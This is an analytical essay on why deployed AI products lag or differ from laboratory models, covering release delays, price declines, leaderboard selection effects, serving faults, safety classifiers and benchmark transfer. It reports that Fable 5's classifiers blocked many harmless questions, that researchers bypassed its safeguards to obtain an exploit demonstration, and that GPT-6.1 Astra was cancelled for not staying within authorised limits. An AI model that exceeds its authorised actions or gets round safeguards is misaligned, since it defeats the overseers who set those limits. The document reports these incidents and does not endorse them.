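A laboratory system can be ahead of its developer's products, as results from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad show. Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The competition's graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

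Google began selling a related system, Deep Think, to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August. The gold-medal version took hours on a hard problem, so Google made the commercial version faster. In Google's own tests, the faster version reached only a bronze-medal standard on the same problems. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. The deployment lag was therefore about two weeks for the bronze-standard system and longer for the gold-standard one.

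In a similar case, The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Cost may not be the reason for the delay, since companies also hold models back for safety.

A company can also withdraw a model after putting it on sale. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a research preview. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens in the API, the service developers use to build products on its models. In April it launched GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July, saying that GPT-4.1 had similar or better performance on many important abilities at much lower cost. Some developers preferred GPT-4.5's writing but had to move their products to another model. A forecaster who dates a capability by its first commercial release should check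 that it is still on sale a year later.

With GPT-5, launched in August 2025, OpenAI rations computing less visibly. A component called a router sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, the difficulty, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

A hypothetical example shows why a router appeals to a company. Suppose a message costs 1 unit on the fast model and 10 on the reasoning model. One question in five is hard, and the reasoning model solves 90% of those while the fast model solves 50%. If the router sends 80% of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones to the reasoning model, that model handles a fifth of all messages. The average cost per message is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units, which saves the company 72% compared with using the reasoning model every time. The share of hard questions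 solved falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and users may not know about the drop.

Routing can narrow the deployment gap as well, since most ChatGPT users had not been choosing a reasoning model for themselves.

### How long does a high price delay use?

If the cost of a task starts at C and falls by a factor of f each year, it is C / f^t after t years. Setting this equal to the cost that a buyer can afford, and solving for t, gives:

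years of delay = log(first cost / affordable cost) / log(yearly price fall)

If the cost of a task has to fall from $1,000 to $10, the wait is 2.9 years if prices fall fivefold a year and 2 years if they fall tenfold. The wait depends heavily on the buyer. A tax firm might already pay the $13 per question that Claude Fable 5.1 cost on the Vals AI test, so it would have no wait. If a company offering a free chatbot could afford 5 cents per question for the same quality, it would have to wait 2.4 years at the tenfold rate and 3.5 years at the fivefold rate.

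Rates of five to ten come from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and real software repairs. For each benchmark they fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

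The price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a customer who cares about cost would choose one of these. For the science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9). The software estimate was 4.7, but it comes from only 13 price observations, and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, where a factor below 1 would mean prices rose.

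The next table applies some of their rates to the $1,000 task.

| What the rate describes | Yearly price fall | Years from $1,000 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, lowest performance band | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Science questions, all models | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Science questions, best-value models | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics, best-value models | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| Science questions, highest performance band | 31 | 1.3 |

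Prices fell fastest for the strongest performance, as with the o3 preview. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.1 delivers 300× cost reduction over o3-preview*, GPT-5.1 cost $0.674 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 72.8%, slightly below the 75.7% the preview had scored about eleven months earlier. The claimed 300-fold reduction assumes that the preview cost $200 a puzzle. With ARC Prize's current figure of $26, the reduction is about 39-fold. At a tenfold yearly fall, even a 39-fold reduction would have taken 1.6 years, so the standard rates were too slow in this case.

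Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) covers a later period and far more models. It tracks the posted prices of 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026, with a main analysis that starts in January 2025. Zhu and Gundlach's team disagree about the cost per task, and the way Zhu counts tokens is a reason for caution. He calculates the price per task by multiplying a model's posted price by the number of tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis measured those token counts in July or August 2026, but Zhu also applied them to earlier months, so 66% of his per-task observations depend on a later measurement. If a provider changed how much a model reasons without renaming it, the index would not reflect the change. Zhu's data are better for tracking posted prices, but Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of a benchmark run more directly.

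Forecasters also need to check which kinds of progress a rate includes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and using only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their estimate of 3.22 for the science questions and notes that it is much lower than other measures of efficiency progress. That figure suits a model of how fast AI research improves, but customers also benefit from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so the delay formula should use the full fall in price.

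The formula assumes the first cost is fixed, but the cost of setting records has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. This can happen even while tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

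When first costs rise, affordable products arrive further apart than the records they match. If the first cost grows by a factor of g each year and prices fall by a factor of f each year, two records set one year apart become affordable 1 + log(g) / log(f) years apart. With f = 10, that interval is about a year and a half for g = 3 and more than two years for g = 18. The estimates of g come from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the faster price falls at the top would shorten both intervals. Still, a forecaster who projects laboratory scores forward and assumes a constant delay could be too optimistic about products.

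Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress in scores. On the science questions, the best-value models improved about half as much per year when the cost of the test was held fixed. The effect was smaller for mathematics and software. Among only the seven record-setting models, however, controlling for price made no difference to the trend in science scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

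### Special versions for public rankings

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the same kind of rule developers use for reward models. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead wins just under 52%. Developers advertise high rankings, and many customers have no better way to compare chatbots.

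Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with an LMArena score of 1417 for what it called an "experimental chat version", in a launch message that Willison reproduced. That version ranked second. The downloadable standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, this version fell from second to fifth, which suggests that presentation accounted for some of its lead.

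LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters, and that LMArena was updating its policies. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed uneven quality on online services that were still adjusting their software. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so his account may be second-hand.

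Many models in the ranking had nearly equal scores, so the fall of 30 places was less serious than it sounds. But a reader of the launch announcement would have expected a product that Meta was not offering.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the ranking's rules encouraged this kind of selection. It analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers tested many private versions before a release. Meta had 27 on the main ranking shortly before Llama 4, and Google had 10. If a developer publishes only the best of many scores, that score will be too high on average, because it probably reflects luck as well as quality.

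The researchers tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so these tests show that noise in the scores can move a model several places, but they don't measure the average benefit of testing many versions.

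The paper relies on a simulation for that, and its account is inconsistent. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. Its own simulation, which used identical versions and real voting data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena added that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it distinguished luck from real differences between versions and argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

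LMArena said that any developer may test several versions, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes arrived. It is probably right that luck alone adds little to a score after thousands of votes. But developers test versions that differ, so choosing the one voters like best favours whatever wins votes, including length and flattery. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address this selection among unpublished scores. The researchers also had an interest, because several worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

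"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found evidence that gains from tuning a model for the arena carry over poorly to other tasks. Raising the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in the real ranking.

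### When competition brings products forward

Competition can make a company release a model sooner. Google launched Gemini 3 in late 2025, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He told employees to postpone work on advertising and concentrate on improving the models, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month, four weeks after GPT-5.1, though its executives denied rushing it. The price per million output tokens still rose, from $10 for GPT-5.1 to $14 for GPT-5.2, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports. OpenAI argued that the new model needed fewer tokens for complex tasks.

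A quick release may give early customers a worse product than they would get a few weeks later. Al-Dahle said Meta released the Llama 4 models as soon as they were ready and expected online services to need several days to get them working properly.

Competition can also reduce what customers pay for a given level of performance. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it one point below the month-old Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the general fall in prices comes from competition by comparing all models with open-weight ones, whose prices should already be close to the cost of running them. For science questions, prices fell by a similar factor each year in both groups, 5.3 for all models and 4.6 for open-weight ones. For mathematics, the factors were 11.7 and 4.7, so shrinking profit margins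 may explain more of the fall there, though the confidence intervals overlap.

GPT-6.1 Sol is a recent example of a company undercutting its own flagship. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). ARC Prize's listing for GPT-6.1 Sol is dated 29 September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI says Sol comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, a fivefold fall in cost would take between eight months and a year.

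ARC Prize's scores support the claim that GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra are close. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, compared with 95.0% for the GPT-6 family that includes Astra. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, the scores were 96.4% and nearly 100%. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a larger difference on harder work. The price claim is also plausible. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises its AI costs, gives prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens for the preceding model, GPT-6 Sol, exactly a fifth of Astra's. The saving on a real task could be smaller, because a cheaper model may need more tokens.

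## What do daily operation and safeguards change?

After choosing a model to sell, a developer has to run it for millions of people. The software and hardware between a customer and the model can change an answer even when the model stays the same, and a safeguard can pass the question to a weaker model. These effects are usually small on average but much larger for some users, such as a programmer whose session is sent to a faulty server or a biologist whose questions a filter blocks.

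### The path of one request

Suppose an accountant asks a commercial tax agent how a state treats a partnership credit. The service checks how much of her usage allowance is left, adds its system prompt and the earlier conversation to her question, and screens the request for misuse. It then sends everything to a server, where the model writes its answer one token at a time.

A subscriber's usage allowance can determine whether she gets the best model. When Claude Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After that, they had to buy extra credits or use another model.

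The system prompt can make a model better or worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions on the company's chatbot site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A prompt can also supply facts the model never learned. Willison reproduced a notice informing Claude of the Fable 5 suspension, which happened after Claude's training data ended. Developers who use the API write their own instructions, so their customers may get different behaviour from the same model.

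The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Fable 5's is a million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but long histories are slow and expensive to process, so services often trim them. This can remove text the model needs, such as the earlier reasoning that helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC Prize's games.

The server runs the accountant's request through the model in a batch with other people's, because a chip can process several requests together in little more time than it needs for one. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then produces slightly different totals.

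Developers also save time and memory by storing numbers with fewer digits. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the probabilities 0.4000 and 0.4005 both become roughly 0.4004, while a 32-bit format keeps them distinct. This rounding rarely matters, but when two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

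Few public measurements of these effects exist, and most of the good ones come from companies explaining what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. At the time, the company ran Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips and sold it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

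The earliest fault began on 5 August, sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, and the problem grew. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's cloud, and the share stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer's chance of getting a bad answer from the same model therefore depended heavily on where they bought it.

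About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A low error rate can affect that many people when each of them sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 1 − 0.992^45, or 30%, chance of at least one error. The real errors were not independent. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a poor session from start to finish while others noticed nothing.

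On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its Google chips. The error occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected.

The remaining fault involved both precision and batch size. Before choosing a token, Claude's software discards the least likely candidates, keeping enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the probability. On Google's chips the model calculated these probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits. The most likely token could then differ from one step to another, and the software sometimes dropped the best one. For example, if one step used a token's 32-bit probability of 0.4005 as the cut-off and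 another had rounded that probability to 0.4004, the token would fall below the cut-off.

Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it in Opus 3 and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. It switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

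### Why the tests missed the faults

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tries the change on a small group. These checks did not catch the faults in time. The company says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported, and users complained of different symptoms on different platforms.

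Sampling error also helps to explain it. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right on a 500-question test. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that ruined 0.8% of all answers would lower the score by only about 0.6 points, well below the standard error. A fault that ruined 16% would lower it by about 13 points, which would be easy to notice, but only if the test ran on the affected servers at the right hour. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

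### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published a similar report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a new round of complaints to three changes made in March and April 2026.

One of them was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and the models had not changed, but most Claude Code users were getting less reasoning from them.

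On 26 March Anthropic began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been inactive for an hour, so that they would resume faster. The deletion was meant to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave the code to two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

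The last change was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April to make a wordy new model briefer. It told Claude to limit text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail in the answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

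A drop of that size is hard to detect. If two versions each take a separate 500-question test and score around 80%, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,200 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same ones.

InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff missed the problems partly because they were using different builds from the public. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it properly, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not verify everything in her audit, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. None of the three changes affected the API, so a benchmark run through the API would have shown no decline while Claude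 Code's users were complaining.

Outsiders have tried to measure this sort of drift for years. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and first reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would appear to get much worse. After adding numbers that were not prime, Chen and colleagues reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%. They had also counted code as a failure if it would not run exactly as printed, and the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Such a change can break a customer's software even if the model programs as well as before.

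### One model sold as two products

Companies also change deployed models deliberately to prevent misuse. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

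Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The public model also gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building advanced AI.

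OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers, after Astra became its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety framework.

Filters like these block many harmless requests because harmful ones are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 101, about 100 of them harmless. Anthropic also deliberately blocks requests that are probably safe but close to dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

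### How much the safeguards cost in performance

The two models in each pair have the same weights, so the difference between their scores comes mostly from the safeguards. The table combines figures that R&D World (2026) took from the June system card with a later pair of scores from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The first three tests cover software repair and computer use, and the two Terminal-Bench tests cover longer technical work at a command line.

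| Test | Mythos | Fable | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, version 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified, version 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The safeguards barely lower scores on ordinary programming. They lower the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 more because some of its tasks resemble hacking. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that cites the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and were handed to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those attempts account for the whole gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they scored about 18 points lower than Mythos 5 would have. Opus 4.8 scores only about five points below Mythos 5 on the full test, so either the blocked tasks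 were unusually hard for Opus 4.8 or switching models partway through a task itself lowers scores.

Fable 5 scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1, released twelve weeks later, scored 55.8%. At that pace, a 5.1-point loss equals roughly a month of progress. This may be an underestimate, because part of the improvement may have come from gentler safeguards.

The safeguards affected science questions far more. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second-best result, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. It scored 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Across all of Vals AI's tests, however, the same change in scoring lowered the overall result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A forecaster who looked at the overall score would have missed almost all of the effect on scientists.

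The share of blocked work also depended on the task. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of customers' sessions triggered a fallback, while Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. The pass rate there was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over.

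Some of the blocked questions were clearly harmless. In an informal, unreviewed test in June, seconds0 put 120 ordinary academic questions to Fable 5, and it blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked every question on secondary-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, which has more obvious potential for misuse. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

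Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. By August it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1 in September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filter. Part of the second reduction comes from a policy change that lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code that exploits them.

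### Releases that companies restricted, suspended or cancelled

The first model in this class reached even fewer people. ITPro reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. In June the partners could move to Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much, and the public got Fable 5. In September Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was still available only to vetted US organisations. Other companies could use it indirectly, through a product that scans their code for weaknesses.

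On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quoted Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern.

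Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though US government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

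The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding requests more often than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. A deployment period counted from 9 June therefore includes a gap of almost three weeks, and the product was somewhat different afterwards.

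In late September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Filtering users' requests would not solve that problem. By 20 November ARC Prize was listing results for GPT-6.2, so the public may never get to use GPT-6.1 Astra.

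Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but restricted access at first, according to Business Today. The announcement date is therefore a poor estimate of its general availability date.

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a personalised version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could draw on a user's messages and emails and take actions across several apps. In March 2025 Apple postponed it, saying the work would take longer than expected. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in interviews in June 2025 that the company had a working version but could not make it reliable enough, and had moved to a new design.

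In January 2026, nineteen months after the demonstration, customers were still waiting for a more personalised Siri. Apple and Google announced that month that Google's Gemini models would help to power it, and that it was due later that year. One successful demonstration does not show that an assistant will work nearly every time, as it must when it sends messages on its owner's behalf.

### Do safeguards delay useful products?

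Anthropic argues that strict safeguards let people use Fable 5 sooner. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch, and says that perfecting the filter first would have delayed general release by weeks or months. One of its product leaders told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some harmless requests but wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

That argument depends on whether Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 from the public without the filters. If so, the filters gave most customers the model sooner; if not, they only made it worse. The history of Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's account, since the company withheld that comparable model from the public for two months while it worked on safeguards. The evidence from the suspension is less clear, because strong safeguards did not prevent it but a stricter classifier seems to have helped end it.

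Critics are right that the safeguards got in the way of people doing legitimate work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, although he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available. Anthropic also began keeping customers' prompts and answers for 30 days to detect misuse. ARC Prize would not run its private tests under that policy, which left forecasters without an independent result.

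The safeguards probably let programmers use a much better model sooner, though with some interruptions. Drug researchers gained very little, because in August, two months after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology. By September it had admitted only the first participants to a programme that gives life scientists fuller access. A forecast of AI's effect on drug development should start from the date that programme opens to the wider profession, which may be long after the public launch.

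## Do test scores carry over to real tasks?

A model may do worse at a customer's own work than its test score suggested, even if it is exactly the model the developer tested. Test tasks tend to be cleaner than real ones, with complete instructions and every file supplied. Automatic scoring checks only part of what a customer needs. An average score also doesn't show whether a system fails the same few tasks every time or different ones each day. But a test can also understate a system's ability, if the scoring rejects correct answers or the harness limits the model. Forecasters therefore can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

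### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

The best evidence on automatic scoring comes from programming, where researchers can compare test results with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source projects and developers later fixed. An agent receives the problem report and the project's code, and writes a change. A program then runs the tests from the original fix to check whether the change passes.

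METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this kind of scoring with a fuller human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The reviewers looked for faults in the core function, missing tests, missing or wrong documentation, formatting errors, and code that was brittle or hard to read. They called a change ready to merge into the project only if it had none of these faults.

METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 percentage points), but none of its changes was ready to merge. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time a person would need for the whole task. The automatic score overstated how often the agent finished the work, but a score of zero would understate its usefulness, since an agent that does two-thirds of a job can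 still save a developer time.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), examined SWE-bench itself. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, projects they help maintain. The AI agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

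Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either, and they sometimes reject good work. LeadDev explains that the researchers therefore mixed in unlabelled human-written changes. The projects had already merged all of these changes, and the rate at which maintainers accept them is a fairer standard than 100%. Suppose the maintainers accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI changes that pass the tests. The adjusted rate for the AI is then 35 / 70, or 50%. METR's estimate of one half already includes this kind of adjustment.

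daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, puts the average difference between the automatic score and the merge rate at 24 percentage points. The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and, in some cases, a failure to solve the original problem. The last of these is the most worrying for a buyer. An untidy solution costs a reviewer some time, but a wrong one that passes every test may reach customers.

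The agents had only one attempt at each problem, while a human contributor usually revises the work after comments from the maintainers. METR does not claim that its result shows a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. But anyone who took a SWE-bench score of 60% as the share of real problems an agent could solve alone on the first attempt would have been wrong by about a factor of two. The error would presumably be smaller if a developer gave the agent feedback.

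The study also found weaker evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the automatic score. If later studies confirm this, a forecaster who extends the trend in SWE-bench scores will be more over-optimistic each year, and that error would be much harder to correct than a constant one.

### Two tests of paid work

In the autumn of 2025, two new benchmarks were designed to test AI systems on work that people are paid to do, and their results looked very different. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the professional's on just under half of the tasks.

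A month after GDPval, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, a product called Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval's tasks mostly ask for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce fairly well. The Remote Labor Index includes animation, architectural drawings, product designs, audio and video games. An agent may be unable to watch the video it has edited or rotate the object it has designed, so it can't find its mistakes.

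The freelance projects also took people longer, at an average of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, compared with an average of about 7 hours for a GDPval task. Length matters because one bad component can ruin a whole project. If a project had five independent parts and the AI did each part acceptably 48% of the time, it would complete the whole project acceptably only 2.5% of the time (0.48^5). Real projects don't divide so neatly, and the match with the actual score is a coincidence. But the calculation shows that an agent could do about as well as a professional on short pieces of work and still complete almost no large projects acceptably.

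The standards for judging the work also differ. In GDPval, an imperfect report counts in the AI's favour if the professional's report is no better. A freelance client who receives a damaged file, or a video half as long as she ordered, will reject it without comparing it with a professional's work.

Neither test includes all the difficulties of real work. Both provide the full brief at the start, while clients often change their minds or leave out something important. A tax agent that did well on tasks like GDPval's would still have to find out that a client had forgotten to mention a foreign bank account.

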